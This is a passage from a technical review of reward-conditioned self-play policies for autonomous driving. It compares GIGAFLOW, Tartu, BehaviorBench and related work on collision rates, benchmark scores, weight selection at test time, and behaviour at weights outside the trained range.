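The preferred lane position could also contribute. The cautious car drives half a metre to one side of the lane's middle, which may bring it closer to parked cars or traffic in the next lane. The low arrival speed could matter too, since it can force a car to slow down in the middle of a fast road. Nine of the cautious profile's ten values also lie at the edge of their training ranges, where the policy may have had less training.

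In their benchmark, Distelzweig and colleagues normally count a collision only if the tested car caused it. A stationary car is never at fault, and a car hit from behind is at fault only if it was changing lanes. If they used this rule when comparing the profiles, a cautious car that stopped abruptly and was rear-ended would not have added to its own collision total.

In the realism test, the cautious car's neighbours were all equally cautious, but the cautious profile still had the lowest collision score, both in the interactive scenes and in 1,000 randomly selected ones. Real cars rarely collide, so a low score suggests more simulated collisions. If hesitation caused trouble mainly by provoking less careful drivers, the problem should shrink when every car is cautious. But cars that all hesitate may also confuse one another.

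A researcher could separate these explanations by starting from the normal profile, changing one of the seven parameters at a time to its cautious value, and rerunning the same 1,000 scenes. This would not require retraining the network.

### What to expect from changing one weight

A user can adjust the preferred lane position gradually, as long as there is room on the road. A penalty weight, by contrast, changes the driving only while breaking the rule is still worthwhile, so lowering it towards zero can have a large effect, while raising it further may have none. In Tartu, raising the off-road weight from 0.25 to 1 does not make off-road events rarer.

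A weight will stop mattering at different points in different systems. A GIGAFLOW car that leaves the road at 10 m/s would need an off-road weight of 2 to lose as many waypoints' worth of reward as a Tartu car with a weight of 0.25.

The effect of the red-light weight should level off too. GIGAFLOW's red phases are short, so the earlier calculation suggests that few cars with a weight above about 0.13 would gain by running a light. Counting violations at each weight, as Sisask and colleagues did for off-road events, would show whether the policy has learned this.

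The effect of the collision weight is harder to predict because it depends on the other drivers. Even the ranking of the profiles may change with the traffic. The aggressive profile collided most often among IDM cars, but when every car in the scene had the same profile, the cautious one had the worst collision score.

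## Whether varied traffic makes the policy more robust

A car's crash risk depends partly on other drivers, so it matters which drivers a policy trains with. In ordinary self-play, the other drivers are copies of the policy with the same priorities. Reward conditioning gives each copy its own random reward weights, which the other copies can't see. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say this variety makes the policy more robust. GIGAFLOW's test results are excellent, but it is hard to tell how much the random weights contributed to them.

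### Why hidden weights should help

Suppose a car wants to merge into a gap that is safe only if the driver behind brakes. Merging earns the car 0.1 more reward than waiting, and a crash at 10 m/s reduces its reward by 4 at GIGAFLOW's highest collision weight. If every neighbour brakes, merging is always better, and the policy learns to rely on neighbours braking. If more than one neighbour in 40 does not brake, the average loss from crashes exceeds 0.1 and the car does better to wait. A car with a collision weight of zero loses only 1 in the same crash, so it should keep merging until more than one neighbour in ten does not brake.

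Random reward weights can produce neighbours that are less likely to brake for a merging car, since a driver with a small crash penalty has less reason to brake. If the merging car could observe its neighbour's weights, it would learn to cut in front of careful drivers and wait for reckless ones, which would be useless on a real road, where it can't observe them. When the weights are hidden, the car has to leave enough room for either kind of driver or judge the neighbour by its speed and position.

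GIGAFLOW's policy responds to the behaviour of nearby vehicles. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues staged scenes in which a nearby vehicle either kept a constant speed or did something else. The policy turned left if an oncoming car yielded, and otherwise waited. It also overtook a car that stopped in front of it and changed lanes to avoid one that cut in.

But random reward weights produce only certain kinds of drivers, because all of them use the same network and maximize a reward built from the same terms. No reward weights produce a driver who fails to see another car, so GIGAFLOW has to add inattentive drivers separately.

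### GIGAFLOW on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one GIGAFLOW policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without further training. It beat the best earlier method on each benchmark, although most of those methods had been trained or hand-tuned for the benchmark. All scores are out of 100, and the GIGAFLOW team got the earlier method's CARLA scores by rerunning it in their own setup.

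| Test | Other cars | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | Rule-based, with staged hazards | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | Rule-based, with staged hazards | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | Rule-based, with staged hazards | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenes | IDM, following lane centres | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | IDM, following recorded paths | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

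In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed all of them and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed 56% to IDM cars causing unavoidable collisions, for example by swerving into the tested car, and 42% to scenes that began with a collision already under way.

These results show that the policy can handle traffic models it never trained with. They are weaker evidence that it can handle human traffic. In the recorded scenes, a version of IDM controls the other cars' acceleration and braking, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe these scenes as tests among human drivers. CARLA was also not entirely new to the policy, because GIGAFLOW trains on stretched, sheared and mirrored versions of CARLA's maps.

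The nuPlan test is also fairly easy. PDM, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, scores 92.1, less than two points behind GIGAFLOW. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that a planner can largely solve these scenes by following its lane and checking for collisions.

### 17.5 years between incidents

GIGAFLOW's best-known result comes from a long test in its own simulator, where a car drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, before it hit something or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 km in a San Francisco study.

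However, the long test removed most of the variety that reward conditioning had created. The fifty cars in each world all had the same safety-oriented weights, including the maximum weights for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The test therefore had none of the reckless drivers involved in so many of the collisions in Tartu's training.

The researchers made the driving easier in other ways. They removed the random noise from the cars' movements and used CARLA's regular traffic lights instead of randomized ones. Each car made 15 decisions per second, compared with about three in training, and could observe up to 40 neighbours instead of 20.

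The result is still impressive, and it supports using the policy to simulate calm traffic. But it measures how well careful copies of one policy drive among each other, so it is weak evidence that the policy can handle drivers that aren't copies of it. Policies trained without reward conditioning can also do very well among their own copies.

### Among copies and among strangers

Distelzweig and colleagues tested one such policy, which they trained with only three reward terms, in different kinds of traffic. In each scene, the policy drove one car while another model controlled the rest. The table shows how often the policy caused a collision in 1,000 highly interactive scenes and in 1,000 randomly chosen ones.

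| Other cars | At-fault collisions, interactive scenes | At-fault collisions, random scenes | Goals reached, interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the tested policy | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive profile | 0.9% | 0.8% | 96.2% |
| Mixture of the three profiles | 3.1% | 1.5% | 86.8% |
| Normal profile | 3.4% | 1.0% | 88.8% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.4% | 80.2% |
| SMART, trained on human driving | 4.6% | 1.7% | 81.5% |
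| Cautious profile | 5.9% | 2.1% | 76.0% |
| Replayed human trajectories | 21.2% | 9.5% | 63.7% |

In the interactive scenes, the policy caused eight times as many collisions among IDM cars as among its own copies. Apart from its own copies, it did best among aggressive drivers, with nine collisions compared with five among its copies. This is probably because aggressive drivers resemble it, since it trained with a collision weight of only 0.5 and no comfort penalty, close to the aggressive profile's settings. Cautious drivers behave very differently, and a policy trained among cars that keep moving may run into one that hesitates.

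A designer who wants robust driving therefore can't simply add reckless drivers to the traffic. This policy had more trouble with cautious ones.

The policy would probably cause fewer collisions among real drivers than among replayed cars. Replayed cars follow their recorded path even if another car is in the way, whereas a real driver would often brake. Still, the result with replayed cars suggests that the policy relies heavily on others to make room.

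Two rule-based planners, PDM and IDM, caused collisions in only 3.1% and 3.6% of the same scenes with replayed cars. But they reached only 21% and 12% of their goals, so they may have avoided collisions mainly by not attempting difficult manoeuvres.

More training did not solve the problem. When Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved at different points during training, its collision rate among copies of itself was always close to zero, while its rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times as high and did not steadily improve. The gap between the two rates was even larger for a second unconditioned policy, which had a collision weight of 3 and the full set of comfort and lane terms. Penalizing collisions more heavily evidently did not prepare it for unfamiliar drivers.

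### Whether reward conditioning is the cure

Distelzweig and colleagues call reward conditioning a compelling solution to this problem and cite GIGAFLOW's robustness. But their experiment shows only that a policy can overfit to its own copies. Besides its random weights, GIGAFLOW differed from their policy in having much more training, longer episodes, noisy vehicle movements, random traffic lights and cars that braked without warning. Any of these could help a policy cope with unfamiliar traffic.

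The two policies have one test in common, nuPlan's Val14. An unconditioned policy trained on nuPlan's own maps scored 67.2, and GIGAFLOW scored 93.8. Much of this difference probably comes from the reward, because the unconditioned policy had no incentive to drive comfortably and scored 39 for comfort, while GIGAFLOW scored 96. Their scores for avoiding at-fault collisions were closer, at 91.5 and 98.4, and that difference could have any of the causes above.

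An ablation, which removes one feature and leaves the rest unchanged, is a better test. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran ablations with reduced compute, including one without reward conditioning and one without reward randomization. For each version, they added up the points it lost on nuPlan, Waymax and the LAV routes in CARLA. They present the totals in a bar chart but do not discuss how much either change mattered.

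Comparing versions of a policy with and without reward conditioning can also mix two benefits of conditioning. The conditioned policy trains among varied drivers, and the tester can set its weights for careful driving. If the version without conditioning still had random weights but could not observe them, it would learn to drive for the average collision weight of 1.5. The tester could give the conditioned version a weight of 3. The version without conditioning could therefore do worse even if varied traffic made no difference.

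An experiment to isolate the effect of the traffic must train the unconditioned policy with the same fixed weights that the conditioned policy receives in the test. BehaviorBench already has nearly everything required for this experiment. Its second unconditioned policy and its conditioned policy trained for the same number of steps and have networks of almost the same size. The unconditioned policy's fixed settings all lie within the conditioned policy's training ranges, except the permitted arrival speed, which is 100 m/s for the unconditioned policy and at most 30 m/s for the conditioned one.

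A researcher could lower that setting to 30, retrain the unconditioned policy and run both policies in all eight kinds of traffic. If varied traffic helps, the gap between the collision rate among familiar drivers and the rate among IDM or replayed cars should be smaller for the conditioned policy. Distelzweig and colleagues tested their conditioned policy as a planner only among IDM cars.

The paper's own remedy is a hybrid planner, which leaves the training unchanged. The hybrid uses PDM whenever PDM finds an acceptable path. Otherwise, it simulates the unconditioned policy's eight most probable actions for one second each and chooses the one with the best result. This reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5% among IDM cars and from 5.9% to 1.7% among cautious drivers. Among replayed cars, the rate was still 14.6%. The hybrid also reached fewer goals among IDM cars, 66.7% instead of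 80.2%.

### Why Tartu fell short

Tartu used reward conditioning, and its policies still did much worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA:

| CARLA driving score | Tartu, max-pooling network | Tartu, Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |

Random weights are clearly not enough to make a policy good at CARLA. But the Transformer lost points mainly by running red lights, ignoring stop signs and failing to complete its routes, which have little to do with how it treats other drivers. Its rates of collision with other vehicles on the three sets of routes were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10, close to GIGAFLOW's 0.07, 0.00 and 0.08.

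Sisask and colleagues trace many of these failures to the training. They never penalized cars for passing a stop sign, because they treat every stop-sign line on their map as a yield line. After reviewing 110 red-light violations, they estimate that 84% came from a difference between the rules in CARLA and in Tartu's simulator. CARLA can count a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line, but Tartu's simulator doesn't. In the other 16%, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which brought no red-light penalty in training.

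The policies also had disadvantages unrelated to their traffic. They had not trained on CARLA's maps, their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and they trained on less than a tenth as much driving. Sisask and colleagues found in early experiments that network size made little difference, but they still suggest larger networks and longer training as one way to close the gap.

The Waymax results show more clearly how the policies handle other cars. The Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes and the max-pooling network in 4.32%, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW. In 14% of the 56 failures the researchers examined, the policy's car hit a car that braked ahead or to the side. In 13%, it left too little room when passing another vehicle, and in 11% it moved into an occupied lane and the other car hit it.

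Some failures look like overfitting to self-play. In CARLA, the Tartu car sometimes pulled out to pass another vehicle while a third was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but neither moved out of the way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles, even though those policies trained among drivers with random, hidden weights. Reward conditioning may have reduced this reliance without removing it.

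### Adding human data

A policy also has to learn conventions, such as who goes first at a junction. Two cars can avoid a collision equally well whichever one waits, as long as both follow the same convention. Randomizing the weights on collisions or comfort gives the policy no incentive to learn the human convention.

Sisask and colleagues tested the policy in 63 scenes where a car on a main road met one from a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. The policy had learned a safe way to handle junctions with copies of itself, but human drivers on a main road usually expect the other car to wait.

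In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) argue that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that are effective but alien to people. They describe earlier remedies based on reward engineering and domain randomization (random variation of the simulated world) as brittle and labour-intensive. They instead combine self-play with a small amount of human data. This seems well suited to learning conventions, since choosing between two workable conventions should take far fewer examples than learning to drive.

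GIGAFLOW's realism score also suggests that avoiding collisions and driving like a person are partly separate skills. On the 2023 version of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 without any human data, while the best listed model scored 0.66 and recorded driving scored 0.72. It matched or beat most of the other models on collisions, but scored only 0.26 for realistic speeds, compared with 0.43 to 0.48 for the best listed models.

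Training on human data alone does not make a policy robust either. In BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, the imitation model SMART caused collisions in 4.3% of scenes when it drove both the tested car and the other cars. The rate rose to 14.3% among IDM cars and 15.3% among cautious ones, both much higher than the unconditioned self-play policy's rates.

The two approaches can be combined, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adding recorded scenarios to self-play. Sisask and colleagues see human data as useful where a reward is hard to write. For example, they have not found a general way to detect automatically whether a car yielded at a stop line, so they cannot simply penalize a failure to yield.

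BehaviorBench's simulator also lets researchers mix IDM and replayed cars into the training traffic. Replayed cars would expose the policy to drivers who never react to it, which varying the reward weights alone cannot do. But with too many replayed cars, the policy may learn that other drivers never give way and become too cautious to merge.

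## Setting the weights at test time

To drive with a conditioned policy, an operator chooses a conditioning vector, rescales it as in training and feeds it to the network at every step. The operator can change the driving style by changing the vector, without retraining the network.

The operator also decides how to choose an action from the network's probabilities. The training program samples actions from these probabilities. In the tests of *CounterPlay*, the car always takes the most probable action, which avoids unlucky samples but can leave the car stuck. If waiting has a probability of 60% at every step and moving off has 40%, the car waits forever, whereas sampling would soon get it moving.

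### The settings that driving projects use

Rowe and colleagues test their policies with one fixed vector, which they call a nominal careful driver. Sisask and colleagues set every reward weight to its training maximum. The table shows both settings and where each value lies in its training range.

| Parameter | Gigapixel | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 3 (maximum) | 1 (maximum) |
| Off-road | 3 (maximum) | 1 (maximum) |
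| Red light | 1 (maximum) | 1 (maximum) |
| Comfort | 0.05 (maximum) | 0.01 (maximum) |
| Lane alignment, in thousandths | 25 (maximum) | 25 (maximum) |
| Lane centring, in thousandths | 3.8 (middle) | 2.5 (maximum) |
| Reversing, in thousandths | 5 (upper half) | none |
| Forward motion, in thousandths | 2.5 (middle) | fixed |
| Time, in thousandths | 0.025 (middle) | none |
| Speeding | 0 (minimum) | none |
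| Preferred lane position, in metres | fixed | 0 (middle) |
| Goal radius, in metres | 5 (lower half) | 3 (maximum) |
| Arrival speed above the top recorded speed, in m/s | 5 (maximum) | none |

Setting every weight to its maximum is simple, but it does not change the balance between safety and comfort. The ranges for Tartu's collision, off-road, red-light and comfort weights all start at zero, so each maximum is twice the training average. Using the maximums therefore doubles all four penalties relative to the waypoint reward but leaves their importance relative to each other unchanged. A user who wanted to put safety ahead of comfort would have to set the comfort weight lower.

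The careful driver in Gigapixel is not penalized for speeding, and Tartu has no speeding term. In Waymax, Tartu's Transformer drove 120% of the recorded drivers' distance even with every penalty at its maximum.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every car in GIGAFLOW's long safety test the same reward weights for careful driving, but a company testing another planner might want to give each simulated car different weights.

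### Searching for a higher score

An operator can also try many vectors and keep the one that scores best, which takes test drives but no training. *CounterPlay* shows how much there is to gain. The researchers started with a conditioned policy that they had trained for 100 billion steps with BehaviorBench's recipe. They tested it in the 1,000 interactive scenes with all eight kinds of traffic, using the normal profile, the aggressive profile and the average of the two, with the same arrival rules for all three.

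The policy scored 58.5 out of 100 with the normal profile, 64.2 with a profile halfway between normal and aggressive, and 69.9 with the aggressive profile. The researchers also trained the policy for another billion steps with each of nine other methods. None of these changed its score with the normal profile by more than half a point, so changing the profile helped far more than the additional training.

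The aggressive profile scored highest on the benchmark because it reaches more goals, and a drive that misses its goal scores zero. A completed drive earns points only for comfort, lane alignment and lane centring, and the aggressive profile gives these almost no weight. Its comfort weight is zero, and its alignment weight is a fifteenth of the normal profile's.

The rate of at-fault collisions also rose, from 3.8% to 4.4%, or about 50 more collisions in 8,000 drives. The benchmark gives a score of zero both to a drive that ends in a crash and to one where the car waits until time runs out. A search that maximizes this score will therefore favor weights that cause an extra crash if they also produce more than one extra completed drive of similar quality. Because nuPlan ignores red lights, a search there might lower the red-light weight to zero. An operator who runs such a search needs to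 limit the collision rate separately or choose a score that treats crashes as worse than delays.

An exhaustive search also takes a lot of computation. With 8,000 drives per vector, trying three values for each of ten weights would take 472 million drives. Testing 200 random vectors would take only 1.6 million drives of about nine seconds each. The best of the 200 will have scored well partly by luck, so the operator should test it again on new scenes.

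### Fitting the weights to one person

A benchmark score cannot tell an operator which style a particular passenger would like. One source of information is a recording of that person's own driving. Let aₜ be the action the person took at step t and oₜ what the policy would have observed there. The operator can then look for the vector w that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximizing

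log π(a₀ | o₀, w) + log π(a₁ | o₁, w) + …

where π is the trained policy. Only w changes during this search.

Suppose that at a certain kind of junction, the policy waits with probability 0.9 under a cautious vector and 0.3 under an aggressive one. A person waits at four such junctions and goes at a fifth. The probability of this sequence is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066, under the cautious vector and 0.3⁴ × 0.7, or about 0.006, under the aggressive one. The recorded behavior is therefore about twelve times as likely under the cautious vector.

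This works only for weights that affect how the person drives in the recorded situations. An uneventful drive provides little evidence about someone's collision weight, and in Tartu an off-road weight of 0.3 would fit about as well as one of 0.9, because both lead to similar driving. If a person drives slowly to save fuel and the reward has no fuel term, the search may also mistakenly assign them a high comfort weight.

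People may also want a gentler ride as passengers than they give when they drive. In that case, the operator can ask them to compare rides. In the earlier example, the moderate driver is best for speed weights between 0.4 and 0.6. A passenger who prefers the smooth driver's ride to the fast driver's has a speed weight below 0.5. If they also prefer the moderate ride to the smooth one, their speed weight is above 0.4, so two answers are enough to choose the moderate driver.

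With ten weights, the passenger would have to compare many more rides. The passenger's answers can also contradict each other, and some preferences do not correspond to any weighted sum. To ask fewer questions, an operator could ask only about comfort and lane position and keep the collision, off-road and red-light weights fixed. This would also prevent passengers from choosing weights that make the car run red lights.

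### Why a weight is a poor control for a person

A passenger wants to choose a result, such as softer braking, but a weight sets only the penalty for one kind of driving. As the earlier tests showed, the result also depends on the other weights, and it may stop changing once the weight is high enough.

The reward has no term for giving way to pedestrians, so an operator has no weight to adjust for it. Sisask and colleagues tested 64 scenes in which a pedestrian waited at a crosswalk, and the car stopped in 39% of them. When the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, the car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. All the weights were already at their maximum, so an operator who wanted the car to give way more often would have to add a term and train again.

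A control works better if it names the desired behaviour directly, like the preferred lane position, which is in metres. Another solution is a single slider that blends two tested profiles:

w = (1 − s) × normal + s × aggressive

At s = 0.5, the collision weight is 1.6 and the comfort weight is 0.025. Passengers may not judge the driving at this setting to be halfway between the driving at the two ends of the slider, so the operator should measure the results at several positions and label the slider with them. With Adam and Schmidtner's traffic-light controller, for example, a city could choose an average bus delay in seconds without knowing the corresponding weight.

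### Retrying failures in another style

A fixed weight vector gives the car the same priorities in every scene, but a driving style that works at one junction may leave it stuck at another. In the interactive scenes, the starting policy of *CounterPlay* ran out of time in 23.1% of drives at the normal setting, six times as often as it caused a collision. The method uses other settings to find how the policy could have completed such drives, then trains the policy to drive that way at the normal setting.

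When a car in self-play crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time, the program searches for an earlier moment when the failure was still avoidable. It saves the simulation every five steps, including the memory of every car's network, and considers the points saved between 0.5 and 6 seconds before the failure. It calculates the midpoint between the critic's highest estimate at these points and its estimate at the failure, then restarts from the last saved point with an estimate at or above that midpoint. If the estimates fell from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, it restarts from the last point with an estimate of at least 0.5.

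From there, a frozen copy of the policy drives the scene six times, once with the car's original weights and once with each of five profiles (cautious, normal, aggressive and the two midpoints between neighbouring ones). The other cars keep their own weights but can react to what the car does. All six runs use the same random numbers to draw actions, so that a retry is less likely to succeed by luck.

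A retry qualifies if the car reaches its goal in time, without colliding or leaving the road, and does better than in the run with the original weights. Any other vehicle that crashes or leaves the road in the retry must also have done so in the original run, at the same time or earlier. The program ranks qualifying retries first by how few other vehicles crash or leave the road, then by how soon the car arrives. It does not compare returns, because each profile has its own reward function.

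The program then reruns both the original and the best retry with new random numbers, and discards the retry if it fails this time. It found a qualifying retry in 41% of searches, and 88% of those retries passed the second test, so about 36% of searches produced a usable example.

Finally, at each step of the successful retry, training moves the policy's action probabilities under the normal profile closer to those the frozen policy had under the successful profile. For example, if an aggressive driver completed a merge, the normal driver learns to drive more like it in that situation. Ordinary self-play training continues at the same time.

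These retries also show that an operator can change the weights during a drive, at least with this network. In training, a car keeps the same weights for the whole episode, whereas a retry combines new weights with the memory the network built up under the old ones. The policy still completed many of the drives after the change.

### What the retries achieved

The additional training took one billion steps, including the failed retries, or 1% of the original amount. The next table compares the results in the interactive scenes with those of four alternatives. Each cell gives the score, followed by the rate of at-fault collisions. In the third and fourth rows, the normal setting was trained to copy the aggressive or the cautious profile everywhere, without any search for failures.

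| Policy | Normal | Halfway | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.5 (3.8%) | 64.2 (4.0%) | 69.9 (4.4%) |
| More ordinary self-play | 58.7 (2.2%) | 64.7 (2.8%) | 69.5 (3.1%) |
| Copying the aggressive profile | 65.4 (4.5%) | 70.1 (4.6%) | 66.2 (5.1%) |
| Copying the cautious profile | 61.2 (1.9%) | 65.8 (1.9%) | 68.9 (2.2%) |
| Learning from successful retries | 66.6 (2.6%) | 73.6 (1.8%) | 73.6 (1.9%) |

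At the normal setting, the retries raised the score by eight points and reduced collisions. Using the aggressive profile in every scene raised the score almost as much but increased collisions. An aggressive style therefore helps in some scenes and causes crashes in others, and the search can pick out the scenes where it helps.

Most of the gain came from drives in which the starting policy had run out of time. The new policy completed 45.9% of these, compared with 4.9% after further ordinary self-play. But it failed in 4.9% of the drives that the starting policy had completed. Per 1,000 drives, the new policy completed about 106 that had timed out and 33 that had ended in a crash or off the road, and failed in about 34 that the starting policy had completed.

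Both the change of style and the choice of restarting point mattered. When the retries kept the original weights, the score was 59.8. Restarting at a fixed time before the failure gave 62.8 for one second, 65.2 for three and 64.6 for five. Using only the aggressive profile for the retries gave 65.8, less than a point below the full set of five, but raised the collision rate from 2.6% to 3.1%. Using only the cautious profile gave 57.0, lower than before the additional training. The policy evidently learned mainly from more assertive driving, and the other profiles added a little safety.

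The improved policy also uses one fixed vector, yet it completes nearly half the drives in which it used to wait too long, so the results do not show that a fixed vector is a mistake. At the normal setting, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 4 and reaching the goal adds 1, so going is better than waiting until time runs out if the risk of a crash is below 20%. Many of the timeouts therefore probably happened because the policy had not learned the best way to drive with those weights.

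A fixed setting can still be a poor choice. The starting policy scored higher with the aggressive vector than the further-trained policy did with the normal vector, though it had more collisions. After the additional training, moving from halfway to aggressive no longer raised the score, and the halfway setting was at least as good as either end. The training thus changed how the policy responds to the vector, so an operator with a labelled slider would have to measure the effect of each position again.

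All these tests used the same starting policy and simulator, and they did not measure whether the improved policy caused more trouble for the vehicles around it. The search also cannot find a solution that needs a style outside the five profiles. The researchers suggest learning to propose new styles instead of choosing them by hand.

### Passing the weights on to a camera-based policy

The policies described so far receive exact positions of cars and lanes, while a real car must rely on sensors such as cameras. Training a large image network directly by self-play takes a great deal of compute. *TerraTransfer* and Rowe and colleagues therefore use a conditioned policy as a teacher for a camera-based student. The student still takes the reward weights as an input, but it may not respond to them as its teacher did.

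In *TerraTransfer*, the teacher receives the reward weights together with the car's own speed and position. The student reuses the layers that process these inputs, as well as the final layers that choose the action, without changes. It replaces only the parts that process the road and the other vehicles. In their place, two small adapters on top of a pretrained image network learn to produce similar features from camera images.

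This design should help the reward weights keep their effect. The teacher's features for the road and the traffic do not depend on these weights, so the student can learn the same features for every driving style. But training compares the features only along their main directions of variation, 9 of 64 for the road and 13 of 64 for the traffic, so the student could miss a detail that matters only to an unusually cautious driver. Training also compares the action probabilities, which do depend on the reward weights. This could restore the detail if the examples include cautious settings.

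A student that copies its teacher's actions well on recorded images at one setting of the reward weights could still drive badly, at that setting or another. When the researchers trained a student only on the teacher's action probabilities, it matched them more closely than a student trained with the full method, but it drove worse in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes as realistic images. It scored 0.319, compared with 0.490 for the full method and 0.520 for the teacher.

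Rowe and colleagues explicitly train their student to respond to the weights. The student drives every car in a simplified simulator that renders vehicles as boxes. In each situation it reaches, the teacher takes over in a copy of the simulation and drives for four seconds to show what the student should have done. Both receive the same randomly drawn weights, so each demonstration matches the driving style those weights specify, such as aggressive or cautious.

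Before using these demonstrations, the researchers discard any in which a car crashes or leaves the road. This makes sense for training a safe driver, but it also removes some of the most reckless examples. At a low collision weight, the student learns only from risky driving that didn't end in a crash, so it may drive differently from the teacher.

The last step adapts the student to real camera images. Its planning layers stay frozen while its image layers learn to produce similar outputs for a real image and a simplified picture of the same scene. This step would also have to include different reward weights to preserve the full range of driving styles. Otherwise, a style that works on simplified pictures could change on real images.

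One version of the student proposes 64 paths and follows the one it predicts will get the highest benchmark score. The weights can influence the proposals, but the benchmark score does not depend on them. So if the proposals include both a gentle path and a fast one, the car may choose the same one whatever style the passenger has selected. The other version avoids this problem by producing a single path, but it scored 33.2 out of 100 in HUGSIM, compared with 38.5 for the first version.

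Both projects report their main results as one score per policy, without comparing driving styles. The hardest HUGSIM scenes, in which other cars may try to cause a collision, would be a good place to compare them. In those scenes, the 64-path student scored 21.6, while the same kind of network trained on human driving scored 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that their student often gave way and got stuck, while the other network tended to drive fast enough to escape. Over all the scenes, however, the student's average speed in a collision was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the other network. Rerunning the hardest scenes with a lower collision weight would show whether the careful setting caused the car to get stuck, and whether the camera-based policy still responds to the weights.

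## Unexpected behaviour at untrained and rarely trained weights

If the car drives strangely after an operator enters a new conditioning vector, there are four possible causes. One of the weights may lie outside its training range, or the combination of weights may have been very rare in training. The network may have learned to drive badly even at weights that were common in training. Or the reward may omit something important, in which case even a perfectly trained policy would misbehave. Identifying the cause matters because a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

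### Weights outside the training range

BehaviorBench draws the collision weight between 0 and 3 during training, and the rescaling maps this range to inputs between −1 and 1. If an operator enters 6, hoping for a more careful driver, the network receives an input of 3. Training never corrected the policy's behaviour at such an input, so the car's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates from the range it was trained on.

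Even a simple pattern learned in training can fail at weights outside the training range. Tartu's Transformer has a FiLM layer, which multiplies each feature by a number calculated from the conditioning vector. Suppose one feature marks gaps in the traffic, and its multiplier falls in a straight line from 2 at a collision weight of 0 to 0.5 at the training maximum of 1. At a weight of 2, the multiplier would be −1, so the feature would change sign and the later layers would receive a signal that never occurred in training.

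Mistakes with units can produce much larger inputs. If an operator enters 15 instead of 0.015 for lane alignment, the rescaled input is about 1,200. In a network that doesn't limit its internal values, a number this large can outweigh all the inputs about the road and the other cars, so the car may take the same action wherever it is. BehaviorBench's network contains an LSTM, which limits its outputs, but a huge input can push those outputs to their limits, where the traffic has little effect on them.

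Operators who want collisions to count for more relative to comfort can sometimes stay within the trained range by lowering the comfort weight instead of raising the collision weight. Lowering the comfort weight doesn't change the balance between avoiding collisions and making progress, because the goal reward is fixed.

### Experiments with unseen weights

No driving project appears to have published a test of reward weights outside the training range or in a region deliberately left out of training. The closest direct test is the Doom experiment described earlier, in which a network trained on weights between 0 and 1 did very badly when the weight on kills became negative. A negative weight reverses an objective, whereas raising the weight on a penalty only strengthens it, so going slightly above a maximum is probably less dangerous than this result suggests.

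Some researchers have extrapolated the network's parameters instead of its inputs. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a traffic scenario generator that blends the parameters of a realistic model and an adversarial one, using a blending factor between 0 and 1. Direct extrapolation with factors outside that range quickly made the model unstable, and its rewards dropped sharply. Adding multiples of learned directions in parameter space worked much better and pushed the scenarios beyond the trained range in a controlled way.

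*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a more gradual breakdown in models that write code. Extrapolating their parameters well past the two trained models continued a trade-off between wrong answers and programs that exceeded their resource limits. At more extreme settings, the models solved a smaller share of problems, mostly because they ran out of tokens before finishing. The safe range was narrower for a model with 7 billion parameters. Neither paper changes reward weights that a network receives as input, so they offer only an analogy for driving, where extrapolation may also work for some distance and then fail, with the distance varying from model to model.

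Tests of unseen weights inside the trained range are more common. *One Model for All* (2026) trains language models on a limited set of preference vectors and tests them on others. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the training set includes the vectors that give one objective all the weight. Every valid new vector is therefore a blend of trained ones, and the paper describes its test as interpolation. Most driving weights have no fixed sum, so an operator can easily choose weights outside the trained range.

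*Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) studies a simulated arm with two joints, which is rewarded for reaching a target and penalised for using force. The researchers trained separate PPO agents with force weights of 1 and 5, collected 1,000 examples of each agent's actions, and used them to build models that predict how an agent would act at other weights. At weights of 2, 3 and 4, the average reward ranged from −6.711 for the worst model to −6.093 for the best. The way a model interpolates between trained weights therefore affects reward, even when only one weight varies. However, these models learned to imitate examples from only two settings, whereas a conditioned driving policy trains directly at a huge number of them.

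A comparable driving experiment would need only two training runs, each taking about 160 GPU-hours at BehaviorBench's scale. One BehaviorBench policy would train on all weights. The other would never receive a collision weight above 2 together with a comfort weight below 0.033, which excludes a ninth of the draws. Testing both policies in the excluded region would show how well the second one handles weight combinations it never saw in training.

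### Rare combinations of weights

Every weight can be within its range while the combination is one that training hardly covered. If ten weights are independent and uniform, the probability that all ten fall in the top tenth of their ranges is

(1/10)¹⁰ = 1/10,000,000,000

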